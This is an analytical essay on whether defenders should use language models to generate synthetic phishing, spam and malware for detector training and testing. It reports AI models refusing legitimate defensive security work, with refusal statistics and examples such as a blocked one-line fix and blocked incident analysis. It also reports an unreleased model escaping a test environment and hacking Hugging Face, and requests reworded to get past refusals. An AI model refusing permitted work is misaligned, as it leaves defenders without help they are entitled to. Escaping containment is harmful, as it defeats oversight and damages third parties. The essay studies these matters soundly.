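# Generating Attacks to Train Defences: Synthetic Spam, Phishing and Malware

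## Why spam, phishing and malware detectors need examples of attacks

Spam, phishing and malware detectors, also called filters when they work on email, are programs that label an incoming message or file as malicious or harmless. The simplest ones follow fixed rules, such as a list of known bad links, which attackers evade by changing the link. Newer detectors also use machine learning. Their developers give a program many past attacks and many ordinary items, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it can tell the two apart. Which attacks it can recognise depends on the examples its developers were able to give it.

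Developers usually gather examples of attacks from real mailboxes and from suspicious files that people submit for scanning. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can write convincing phishing emails and working malicious code, so defenders can now also make examples instead of waiting for real attacks. Attack examples that a person or program makes for training or testing are called synthetic attack data, and an AI model that can write them is called a generator. If a synthetic attack is realistic, attackers may also be able to use it.

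### Spam, phishing and malware

Spam is unwanted bulk mail, much of it advertising. It does not necessarily threaten anyone's security or privacy (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025, *E-PhishGen*). It can also be hard to tell from valid mail. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had two LLMs sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. The more accurate one, given only the subject and body text, labelled 4,930 spam messages but only 33 phishing emails as valid.

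A phishing message tries to trick its recipient into giving up a password, making a payment or taking some other action. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written phishing, breaks such a message into a false pretext, a requested action, cues that press the reader to comply, and something to act on, typically a link. Malware is software that does damage when it runs, for instance by encrypting a victim's files for ransom.

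A harmful artifact is an output that could do damage if it got out. For phishing, that means an email convincing enough to fool its reader. Much of the danger is in the text itself, because anyone can add a new link to it. For malware, it means a working program. Measurements taken from the program don't count, and neither does a disarmed sample, which is malware altered so that it cannot run. For spam, it means a message that gets past filters when sent in bulk, since a single message does little harm.

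### From examples to a working detector

Pajola and colleagues describe the usual way to build a detector: collect a representative set of malicious and harmless items, train a model on it, test the model on different data, and deploy it if the results are good enough. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe the collection step for malware in *EMBER2024*. Over 64 weeks, they tracked files that were new to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on files users upload. They checked each file again at least 90 days later, when antivirus companies had had time to update their products. They labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did. They discarded the uncertain cases in between, which left 3.2 million files.

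Removing files with uncertain labels makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against removing them from test data because this biases the sample, and a deployed detector will encounter those files anyway. Email datasets also contain labelling errors. Toth and colleagues found a legitimate inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in Nazario, a phishing collection that researchers have used for years.

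For training, Joyce and colleagues converted each file into up to 2,568 numbers, such as its size and the counts of certain text strings. They then used a standard algorithm to search for combinations of numbers that separate malware from other files. Email detectors may count words in a similar way or process the whole text. Some ask an LLM whether an email is phishing, without training it on phishing examples, but they still need examples for testing.

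A detector's recall is the share of real attacks that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are malicious. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low. Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a cut-off chosen by the operator. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so either figure means little without the other. The detector that Joyce and colleagues trained had a recall of 94.48% at a false-positive rate of 1%, though they note that many malware tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

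The test data should also come from a later period than the training data. Joyce and colleagues trained on the first 52 weeks and tested on the last 12. Many researchers have instead shuffled old and new files together, so the detector trains on files newer than some of those it is tested on. One variant of a malware family in the training set can be enough for the detector to catch related variants in the test set. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, reran well-known Android malware detectors on 259,230 apps in time order and with a realistic share of malware, and found that performance could fall by up to 50%.

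A detector goes out of date as the data it meets in use comes to differ from the data it was trained on. This difference is generally called distribution shift. Malware researchers mostly say concept drift, which *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) defines as change over time in the statistical properties of the data. In phishing, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* that the share of fake-invoice emails asking the victim to make contact offline, for example by telephone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A filter that had learned to look for suspicious links would have had less and less to find in these emails. Fake account warnings still asked the victim to click, but their vocabulary moved from mailboxes and servers to cloud storage and photos.

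The most common remedy, according to *Trident* (2026), is for experts to label a selection of new samples periodically and for developers to retrain the detector with those samples added. This works, but expert labelling is slow and expensive. Some operators retrain on a fixed schedule, and others only when a statistical alarm signals drift. The most common alarms count the detector's mistakes, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that nobody can count mistakes in malware detection until the true labels arrive, often long afterwards.

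### Why real examples run short

Phishing arrives in private inboxes, so researchers need other people's mail to study it, and a public benchmark would have to publish that mail. Park and colleagues obtained 3.8 million reported phishing emails through the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, but its data-sharing agreement prevented them from releasing the collection. Researchers instead use public email collections that mostly date from before 2010. Malware researchers had slightly better public data, but when Joyce and colleagues wrote, the newest large public set with both malicious and harmless files was six years old.

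Large companies have much less trouble getting examples. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* described a language model that the company had trained on phishing, malware and spam. The model also reviews the spam that Gmail users report. Big security firms collect malware from their customers' machines and exchange it with one another, while independent researchers may be unable to afford a commercial feed. Some of the demand for synthetic data therefore comes from people who lack access to real data that others already hold.

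Examples of new attacks are scarce for everyone. Of the 6,787 malware families that Joyce and colleagues identified, 3,124 had five or fewer files in the collection. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had flagged at first. Their detector's area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.997 on the ordinary test files, 0.90 on families absent from its training data, and 0.57 on the files that every product had initially missed. Malware made up half of the ordinary test and only 1 or 2% of the other tests, which alone lowers the score. But the detector did far worse on the evasive files than on the unfamiliar families, even though the evasive files made up a larger share of their test. Defenders would most like more examples of these evasive attacks, which would also be the most dangerous to copy.

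### What generated attacks are for

Synthetic attacks can help to train detectors, test them, and teach staff to recognise phishing. One collection may serve several of these purposes. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) offers 146 synthetic emails set in an invented company, for use in testing detectors, along with records of how human participants judged them. But each use has different requirements. A staff exercise needs emails that persuade people. A training set needs variety and correct labels, and can tolerate some clumsy examples. A test set has to resemble what attackers will send, or its score will be misleading. The dispute over generated attacks is mainly about their use with detectors.

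Arp and colleagues list synthetic data both as a way to fill out an unrepresentative dataset and as a source of bias. One of their experiments shows how such bias can arise. They trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and its recall was 96%. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, recall was 85%. The web address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. A filter trained on ordinary mail written by people and phishing written by a machine could similarly learn to recognise the machine's style.

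The simplest way to use generated attacks is to add a batch to the training data once. Adversarial training goes further and aims the attacks at the detector itself. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a detector mislabels it, and adversarial training means training on such examples so that the detector resists them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal, for image recognition, as a formula that malware researchers have since taken over:

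min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is an item from the training data, such as a file, and y is its correct label. A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could produce, and x′ is one of them. The detector is f, and θ (theta) is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts, so f_θ(x′) is the detector's output for the altered item. The loss, L, measures how wrong that output is. "Max" picks the altered version with the highest loss, E takes the average over all items, and "min" picks the θ that makes this average as small as possible. In practice, a program searches for alterations that raise the loss, trains the detector on them, and then searches again using the updated detector.

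The protection a detector gains depends on A(x), the set of allowed changes. For images, Mądry and colleagues allowed only tiny changes to each pixel. For malware, *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) defines the set as the changes that leave the program working, so the search has to consider the file itself (the problem space) as well as the numbers computed from it (the feature space). A low loss protects against attacks inside the set but does not guarantee protection against others. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) add in *How to Train your Antivirus* that adversarial training can make a detector worse on unaltered items, and can even make it less resistant to kinds of attack that it did not train on. The "max" step can also help attackers, because they too can use a program that finds what a detector misses.

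### The price of a false alarm

Training on more attack examples may raise a filter's recall but still make the filter worse to use, because harmless mail far outnumbers phishing. Suppose 1,000,000 emails arrive and 1% of them, 10,000, are phishing. The table gives invented but plausible figures for a filter before and after retraining on additional attacks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 97% |
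| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Phishing emails caught | 9,500 | 9,700 |
| Harmless emails wrongly flagged | 990 | 2,970 |
| Precision | about 91% | about 77% |
| F1 score | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The retrained filter catches 200 more phishing emails and wrongly flags 1,980 more harmless ones, roughly ten for each extra phishing email caught. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a stolen password does compared with a lost invoice.

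If p is the share of attacks in the traffic, precision equals p × recall ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate). *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives this formula for rare events in general. When p is small, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that it was still unclear in the field how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

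Test sets with equal numbers of malicious and harmless examples can hide the problem. EMBER2024 and the synthetic email collection of Pajola and colleagues are both split this way. On such a test, retraining would raise the F1 score of the filter in the table from 0.974 to 0.983, and its developers would report an improvement.

Small rates matter at these volumes. Microsoft (2025) reports screening an average of 5 billion emails a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean nearly five million wrongly flagged messages daily. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise* (2026), the company flagged 8.3 billion phishing emails in three months. That is a little under 2% of the mail at that daily volume, not far from the 1% in the example. According to Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), Gmail blocks more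 than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. This is a recall figure given without a false-positive rate, so readers can't use it to work out how much harmless mail Gmail also blocked.

### Three positions on generating attacks

One view is that defenders should not create new attacks, because every realistic example is harmful material that could leak or be reused. Another is that defenders should generate attacks freely, because attackers can use the same models and detectors need examples of new attacks before those attacks reach users. Supporters of verified access would let defenders generate attacks only after the AI provider has checked their identity and purpose.

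## The case against creating new attacks for defence

The view that defenders should not create new attacks is older than language models. For decades the antivirus industry has had a rule against writing malware, even to test its own products. Hawes (2006) wrote in *Respecting the testing* that one of the industry's strongest convictions was that creating viruses "is never justified", and that companies would not employ anyone who had done it.

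A virus in the strict sense is a program that copies itself from file to file and machine to machine, so nobody can recall it once it escapes. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, Bontchev examined proposals to use this copying for beneficial purposes. Wismer (2010), in *to create malware or not to create malware*, drew from Bontchev's paper the general condition that a virus is justified only if nothing else could achieve the same benefit. An ordinary program can do almost any useful task that a virus could, without the risk of spreading.

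Wismer applied the same condition to writing malware for tests. Someone who chooses the lesser of two evils still does wrong if a harmless option was available, and Wismer thought testers had harmless options. This argument against creating malware depends on what the alternatives can do, which can change. At Bontchev's prompting, Wismer allowed one exception, for code that exploits a security flaw. Researchers may need to write such code because a vendor may otherwise insist that nobody could exploit the flaw.

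The industry also opposed writing viruses for teaching. *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (Ford and Allen, 2008) describes a public letter in which more than 160 members of the industry argued that writing viruses does not teach people to prevent them. Ford and Allen taught a malware course in Florida in which students built harmless programs that showed how malware hides, and they judged that the problems of writing real malware outweighed the educational benefit. But they reported no immediate damage from a virus-writing course that the University of Calgary had run since 2003.

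### The Consumer Reports dispute

In August 2006 the American product-testing magazine Consumer Reports announced that it had tried 12 antivirus products on 5,500 new viruses. These were variants of viruses from six known categories, according to Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006). The consultancy Independent Security Evaluators had supplied the viruses, though Hawes noted that its president, Avi Rubin, dissociated himself from the tests.

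Antivirus products of the time relied heavily on signatures, patterns that identify a particular piece of known malware. They also used heuristics, which look for suspicious features or behaviour and can catch a virus that has no signature yet. Consumer Reports wanted to measure the heuristics, but a product that already has a signature for every test virus gets full marks even if its heuristics are useless. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, told Datamation that nobody would need prediction if signatures arrived instantly, but that they often did not. Beckford defended the use of variants by saying that virus writers, especially inexperienced ones, mostly modify existing viruses.

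Vendors and testers objected at once to the Consumer Reports test. Igor Muttik of McAfee warned that viruses can leak. The magazine had described its virus variants as the kind readers would most likely meet, and *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review* (Eckelberry) reports Muttik's reply that the testers could not know this. Hawes complained that the magazine had not explained what the viruses were variants of or how anyone had checked them, and added that analysts would eventually have to process them all. *Virus-creating magazine slammed* (Dunn, 2006) reports that Graham Cluley of Sophos compared the test to lighting fires around the country to see which fire station was quickest.

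The complaint about extra work was weak by the industry's own figures. David Emm of Kaspersky Lab told Dunn that the company was adding around 200 signatures a day, so 5,500 variants was about four weeks of its normal additions. The fear of a leak also lacked a precedent. The journalist Larry Seltzer knew of no notorious escape of test malware, and in *Ethics and Virus Testing* (2006) he called the outcry an overreaction. He thought that people who publish software flaws and the code to exploit them had done far more damage to bystanders than malware researchers had, yet the security industry honoured them for publishing.

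Seltzer qualified this support two weeks later in *The Malware Testing Standards Problem* (2006), writing that the columns had defended only the idea of testing heuristics with laboratory-made viruses, not the test Consumer Reports actually ran. Seltzer wanted the test to include real malware as well, and acknowledged that nobody outside the magazine could tell whether the 5,500 files were working viruses, because it had not shared them.

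Consumer Reports used the method again in a later test. An employee told ABC7's *How can you keep your computer safe?* that the laboratory kept its virus variants on a disc in a safe and ran them on a machine isolated from every network. These precautions address the risk of leaks, but not the doubts about the quality of the samples.

### Harley's letter and the retrospective test

David Harley, an independent antivirus researcher, focused on that doubt in a letter to Alan Paller, director of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Paller had written in SANS NewsBites' *Volume VIII* (2006) that vendors should stop complaining and thank Consumer Reports for doing product research for them. In his reply, *AV Testing SANS virus creation*, Harley (2006) conceded that signatures always leave the vendor a step behind the attacker, that heuristics miss many new viruses,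 and that testing heuristics is perfectly reasonable if the tester is competent.

Harley objected that fabricated samples may not be viruses at all. Earlier testers had used corrupted files, scraps of source code and programs that could not replicate, and had almost never checked that each sample worked. Harley suspected that Consumer Reports had used virus-generating programs, which were notoriously unreliable.

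Invalid samples can reverse the ranking of products. Suppose 1,100 of the 5,500 files are harmless. A perfect product flags the 4,400 working viruses, ignores the rest, and scores 80%. A crude product that flags every file scores 100%. The test then rewards false alarms, which make a detector worse in use.

Testers who make their own samples must choose between samples that work, which are dangerous, and harmless imitations, which produce results that mean little. Consumer Reports tested anti-spyware products on Spycar, a set of programs that mimic spyware, and Virus Bulletin's *Testing patience* (2006) criticised the test for using no real spyware. Harley (2017), in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, argued that a product is right to ignore a simulated attack, since the simulation is not malicious.

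Harley proposed the retrospective test as an alternative to creating new malware. The tester stops updating a product on some date, then runs it on real malware that appeared afterwards. Abrams (2006), in *how do you test anti virus for unknown virus detection*, gave the example of a scanner last updated on April 30 and tested on viruses found between May 1 and July 31. The scanner has no signatures for these viruses, so it has to rely on its other methods. The time-ordered test of the EMBER2024 detector worked in essentially the same way.

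A retrospective test also leaves the choice of attacks to real attackers. Alan Solomon, an antivirus pioneer posting to a mailing list as Drsolly (2006), pointed out in *Re* that a virus's author can design it to beat any product they like, and he rated newly written viruses as a test about on a par with throwing dice. Whoever writes the test viruses decides, perhaps without meaning to, which product will do badly.

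Seltzer had tried a retrospective test for a magazine and found that freezing the product for longer yields more new malware to test on, but the result then describes an older version. The freeze need not last long, though. At Kaspersky's rate of 200 new signatures a day, even one week would have yielded about 1,400 items, which would give a margin of error under three percentage points if they were independent. Related variants are not independent, so the true margin would be wider.

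Cloud-based products are harder to test retrospectively, because they consult the vendor's servers while they scan and a tester cannot freeze those servers. A retrospective test also cannot include an attack that nobody has yet sent. Harley's claim that testers did not need to create viruses to measure heuristics holds up well, but it concerns testing and does not settle whether generated attacks could help to train a detector.

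Harley also did not rule out creating malware altogether. The letter left individual researchers to decide whether they needed to write a new variant for testing or development. *Future Threats* (Aycock and Maurushat, 2007) quotes a similar rule from the code of conduct of AVIEN, a network of antivirus professionals. Members promised not to write replicating or destructive code unless their work required it, and in that case to keep the code under strict control and never publish it. By 2017, malware creation had returned to comparative testing, and Harley thought the industry should have talked less about ethics and safety and more about the technical uncertainty of made-up samples.

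### What the testing standards allow

In 2008 vendors and testers set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on good practice. AMTSO issued *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* the same year, and the first principle in the current version (2018) is that testing must not endanger the public. The accompanying guidance forbids testers to create new malware. It also records the members' unanimous disapproval of creating viruses, but says testers can have legitimate reasons to change existing malware.

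How much the ban covers depends on when a changed sample counts as new. AMTSO went through the cases in *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), a paper it adopted in 2009 and structured as a debate.

| What the tester does | Why it might count as creation | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses existing malware with a packing program | Some packers add functions, and a virus that copies its own file would spread in the new form | The malware does nothing that it did not do before |
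| Changes some bytes in an existing file | Any change makes a new variant | The malware's behaviour stays the same |
| Uses a kit that generates malware | The kit produces a new variant | An existing payload adds no new function |
| Writes a new sample | Both sides agree that it is creation | No argument |

Consumer Reports' variants would have fallen somewhere in this table, but the magazine never published enough detail to show where.

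The paper then presents nine reasons for creating samples, along with the arguments against them. One reason is to enlarge a test set: a tester with 1,000 samples could run each through ten packers and have 10,000 files. AMTSO objects that the extra files carry almost no new information. The same objection applies to having a language model rephrase the same few phishing emails. Another reason is to guarantee that no vendor has a signature for the samples. Opponents reply that real malware is plentiful, with over 45,000 new samples a day in 2009, and that vendors who receive the created files may add signatures for malware that no customer will ever meet.

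The best argument for creation in the paper concerns techniques that attackers have not yet adopted. A vendor may claim that its product stops every keylogger, a program that records what someone types. Testing that claim by waiting for criminals to try each new technique could take a long time, and a vendor that prepares early might prevent the threat from emerging. Opponents answer that vendors could waste effort on improbable attacks. AMTSO endorsed neither side, but it refused to condone any public release of malware. Both sides agreed that nobody should publish samples that use new techniques. Bontchev, an honorary member, objected to this neutrality in a comment on Wismer's post, writing that AMTSO should take a clear position and that he would resign if it decided that creating viruses was acceptable.

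Recent figures give the complaint about wasted effort more support than it had in 2006. The security company Palo Alto Networks examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, such as code written by a language model. Only 12 had appeared on customer machines protected by its endpoint product, according to Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Most of the samples were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. Some of the others may have struck machines outside the company's customer base. Still, analysts who study this kind of malware evidently spend much of their time on samples that other defenders made.

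### Publication and the law

A laboratory can keep its samples to itself, but researchers usually want to publish their data so that others can check the results. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out when publication helps misuse more than protection. The balance depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether publication brings more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

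Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because the vendor can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume that the same holds for their work. Phishing, for example, is only partly like a software flaw. A large email provider can update its filter for all its users at once, but phishing also exploits the reader's trust, which a software update can't change. A published collection of convincing emails would do most harm to people whose mail providers were slow to learn from it.

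Keeping quiet about a possible attack can also harm defenders. Aycock and Maurushat considered a researcher who foresees an attack and tells nobody. If a criminal later has the same idea, defenders have lost time they could have used to prepare. They also found the antivirus community unusual within computer security. Cryptographers gave a standing ovation in 2004 to a researcher who presented attacks on widely used algorithms, while speakers at antivirus conferences were accused of giving criminals ideas.

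The law is more permissive than the antivirus industry's rule. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, requires member states to criminalise making or distributing programs designed mainly for offences such as breaking into computers or damaging data. The maker must act without right and intend someone to use the program for such an offence. The article expressly exempts work that has no criminal purpose, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A company that generates malware to test its own detector would therefore normally not commit this offence.

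Some of this research may still be legally risky. National laws differ, and Aycock and Maurushat warned that publishing an attack could count as aiding a crime if someone used it, although they doubted that prosecutors would pursue genuine researchers. Phishing text fits Article 6 less clearly than malware does. The article covers programs and access codes for offences against computers and data, while the convention deals with computer fraud separately. An email written only to trick someone into making a payment is hard to describe as a program for breaking into a computer.

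### Which objections apply to text

Escape is much less of a concern with text, because a phishing email does not copy itself. A leaked collection harms nobody until someone sends the messages. Bontchev made a similar distinction for code, objecting to all virus creation but accepting that responsible researchers sometimes need to write malware that does not replicate. Defenders can also make malware less dangerous by working with disarmed samples. Persuasive text is harder to disarm, because a filter must be trained on the same words that a criminal would reuse.

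The argument that real examples are plentiful works well for spam but less well for phishing. In the later test that ABC7 described, Consumer Reports used made-up variants for viruses but real spam for the spam filters. Antivirus testers could draw on shared malware collections, but privacy prevents researchers from getting most of the recent phishing mail, which a retrospective test of a phishing filter needs. By Wismer's condition, a large email provider would have little excuse for inventing phishing emails to test its filter, and a university group would have more.

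Doubts about validity apply to text at least as strongly as to malware. A tester can check whether a program does damage by running it on an isolated machine, but has to try an email on people to find out whether it would fool anyone. Even a persuasive email may be unlike anything criminals send. Solomon's point also applies, because whoever instructs the language model influences which filters will perform badly.

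Synthetic emails also tend to lack some of the evidence that a working filter uses, such as the sender's history or a linked site's reputation. A filter that passes a message that came from a trusted test account and contains a dead link may be correct, much like the anti-spyware products that ignored Spycar.

Antivirus companies refused to hire virus writers, but this social sanction has no close equivalent for people who write text such as phishing emails. Many employers pay for imitation phishing emails to train their staff. AI companies come closest to the old rule by banning a few activities for every user, whatever the purpose.

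## The case for letting defenders generate attacks freely

A ban on generating attacks restrains only people who use a model that enforces it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's oversight, so criminals can choose one that seldom refuses or remove the safety training from another. A security team that relies on a commercial provider must accept that provider's refusals. Defenders who want fewer restrictions conclude that refusals stop few attacks and mostly burden people who obey the rules.

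Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, describes this burden from a corporate security team's perspective. When a model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand, perhaps during an attack. Bianco thinks this extra work used to be worth accepting because commercial models were so much better than open-weight ones. Now open-weight models have closed most of the gap, while the newest commercial models have tighter safeguards. Bianco wants security teams to have the final say over what their own AI will do. Teams could keep a second model ready for when the first refuses, or use one that never refuses. Bianco does not ask providers to drop safeguards for the general public.

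techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angrier version of the complaint. The author, a product engineer, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in the author's own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser safeguards, but the author objected to waiting days for an answer and handing over an identity document when criminals need nobody's approval.

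These examples involve studying attacks or repairing software, but some defensive work requires making an attack. In InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group explains that a suspected flaw may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. Researchers can hardly confirm that it is dangerous without trying to exploit it. They can then repeat the attack to check the repair. Wismer's rule against creating malware already made an exception for such code.

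Unless a provider verifies who its users are, it can't let security teams generate attacks freely without also letting anyone who claims to belong to one do the same. Supporters of unrestricted generation therefore have to show that criminals would gain little from the extra access.

Their main evidence for this, the supply of open-weight models, also weakens their complaint, because defenders can download the same models. A model good enough to write a criminal's phishing emails is probably good enough to write a university's test emails. The burden then falls mainly on defenders whose employers forbid such models or who lack the hardware and staff to run them.

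### How often models refused student defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse people who are defending computer systems. They analysed 2,390 exchanges, each a single request and reply, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined outright, deflected the request or gave only generic advice. By this measure the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

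| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With a security-sensitive word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
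| Without such a word | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

Models refused requests containing a security-sensitive word 2.72 times as often as other requests. They also refused more often when students said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests without these statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

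This could be a particular problem for automated defence. A company might well begin its instructions to a security agent by saying that the agent is authorised to analyse threats. A person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and leave the system exposed.

Campbell and colleagues also tested what predicts a refusal. A program that used only the listed words and claims of authorisation did little better than guessing, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827. They conclude that the models react to how closely a request generally resembles harmful ones. However, a request's meaning includes what the student wanted done, so some of the refused requests may really have been riskier.

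### How far the refusal figures can be trusted

The refusal count comes from a search for set phrases in the models' replies. One phrase was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. The 34.3% figure for malware analysis is therefore especially doubtful.

Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The search had flagged 100 of them as refusals, while a majority of the three researchers judged 70 to be refusals. The two methods agreed on 80% of the replies, which implies that 35 of the flagged replies were not refusals and that the search missed 5 real ones.

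Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't necessarily follow. A random sample of 200 should have contained only about 24 flagged replies, and this one evidently contained far more. If the same error rates apply to the whole collection, roughly 100 missed refusals would offset roughly 100 replies wrongly flagged as refusals. The overall rate would barely change, although the rates for individual tasks could be badly wrong.

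Some comparisons also involve few requests. The published rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained a listed word and about 6% contained a claim of authorisation. Roughly ten contained both. The models refused half of those, the highest rate in the paper, but ten requests are too few for the rate to be reliable.

Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without security-sensitive words as equivalent in meaning, but they don't show this. A student who wrote "exploit" may have wanted a different kind of help. Their rewriting experiment is better evidence because it kept the task the same, but they rewrote only requests that a model had already refused. Models don't always respond to the same request the same way, so some of these might have succeeded on a second attempt without any rewriting.

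The paper also doesn't show that refusals harmed anyone's defence. Its methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but it reports no result for that comparison. Claude refused about three times as often as Llama, so the students could have avoided many refusals by using a different model.

Most of the tasks, such as tightening a system's settings or reading its logs, did not involve making anything an attacker could send or run. The exceptions included a request for a password-guessing program to train competitors. But a provider could allow nearly all of this work and still refuse to write malware. The study is good evidence that safeguards were too broad, but much weaker evidence that defenders should be free to generate attacks. Campbell and colleagues themselves want safeguards that judge a user's intent and still prevent harmful help.

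### Refusals by current models

All three models in the competition study date from 2024, but an incident in July 2026 shows that the problem persisted. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large volumes of real attack commands and code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

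The company complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The attacker was a model that OpenAI was testing with its safeguards deliberately removed, so the incident is not evidence of what criminals can obtain. It does show that a legitimate defender can lose access to a commercial model during an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other security teams to plan for this.

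It is less clear how much the switch hurt Hugging Face. Bianco writes that it delayed the response, while Hugging Face reports that its AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Bianco points out that a company whose business is hosting open-weight models can change models more easily than most. The team also needed a model to read an attack, which is a smaller request to make of a provider than writing a new one.

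In 2026, security professionals also complained to InternetUA that the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after a provider had verified them. One of them, Chris Thompson of RemoteThreat, thinks such policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. These accounts show that refusals persist, but they include no rates to compare with the 12.2% from the competition.

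*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a related inconsistency. Three leading models refused a request to collect stored credentials and delete audit logs, but complied when the same request had a different introduction. The experts who assessed the request saw little defensive value in it, so a consistent policy might refuse both versions. Supporters of free generation therefore can't assume that every inconsistency is a wrongful refusal.

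Linder and colleagues argue against relying on a user's stated purpose, because malicious users can lie about it. They propose that providers judge the content of a request instead. Providers would consider how much of an attack the reply would carry out, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise the reply demonstrates. They would weigh these against how much the reply would help defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests.

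Under this scheme, log analysis would pass easily and a request for complete, working malware would rate poorly. Phishing text is harder to rate. Writing one email takes little technical expertise, so a single reply gives an attacker little they couldn't write themselves. But the scheme rates replies one at a time, and a phisher benefits from a generator partly because it can write thousands of messages. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that providers also need controls that look across many requests.

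### Safeguards in phishing research

Research on phishing filters provides a more direct test, because the researchers do want harmful artifacts. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT and Llama 3 to generate about 300 phishing emails. They checked by hand whether each email was realistic and followed the instructions, and kept 88 (43 from ChatGPT and 45 from Llama). They partly blamed the models' safeguards for the unconvincing emails they discarded.

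They used the 88 emails only to test filters, and 88 is too few for a precise test. Two of their filters caught all 88, but a filter that misses 2% of such emails would still do that about one time in six, assuming its misses are independent. With 300 usable emails, it would almost never catch them all. If safeguards caused most of the losses, they made it noticeably harder to measure how good these filters were.

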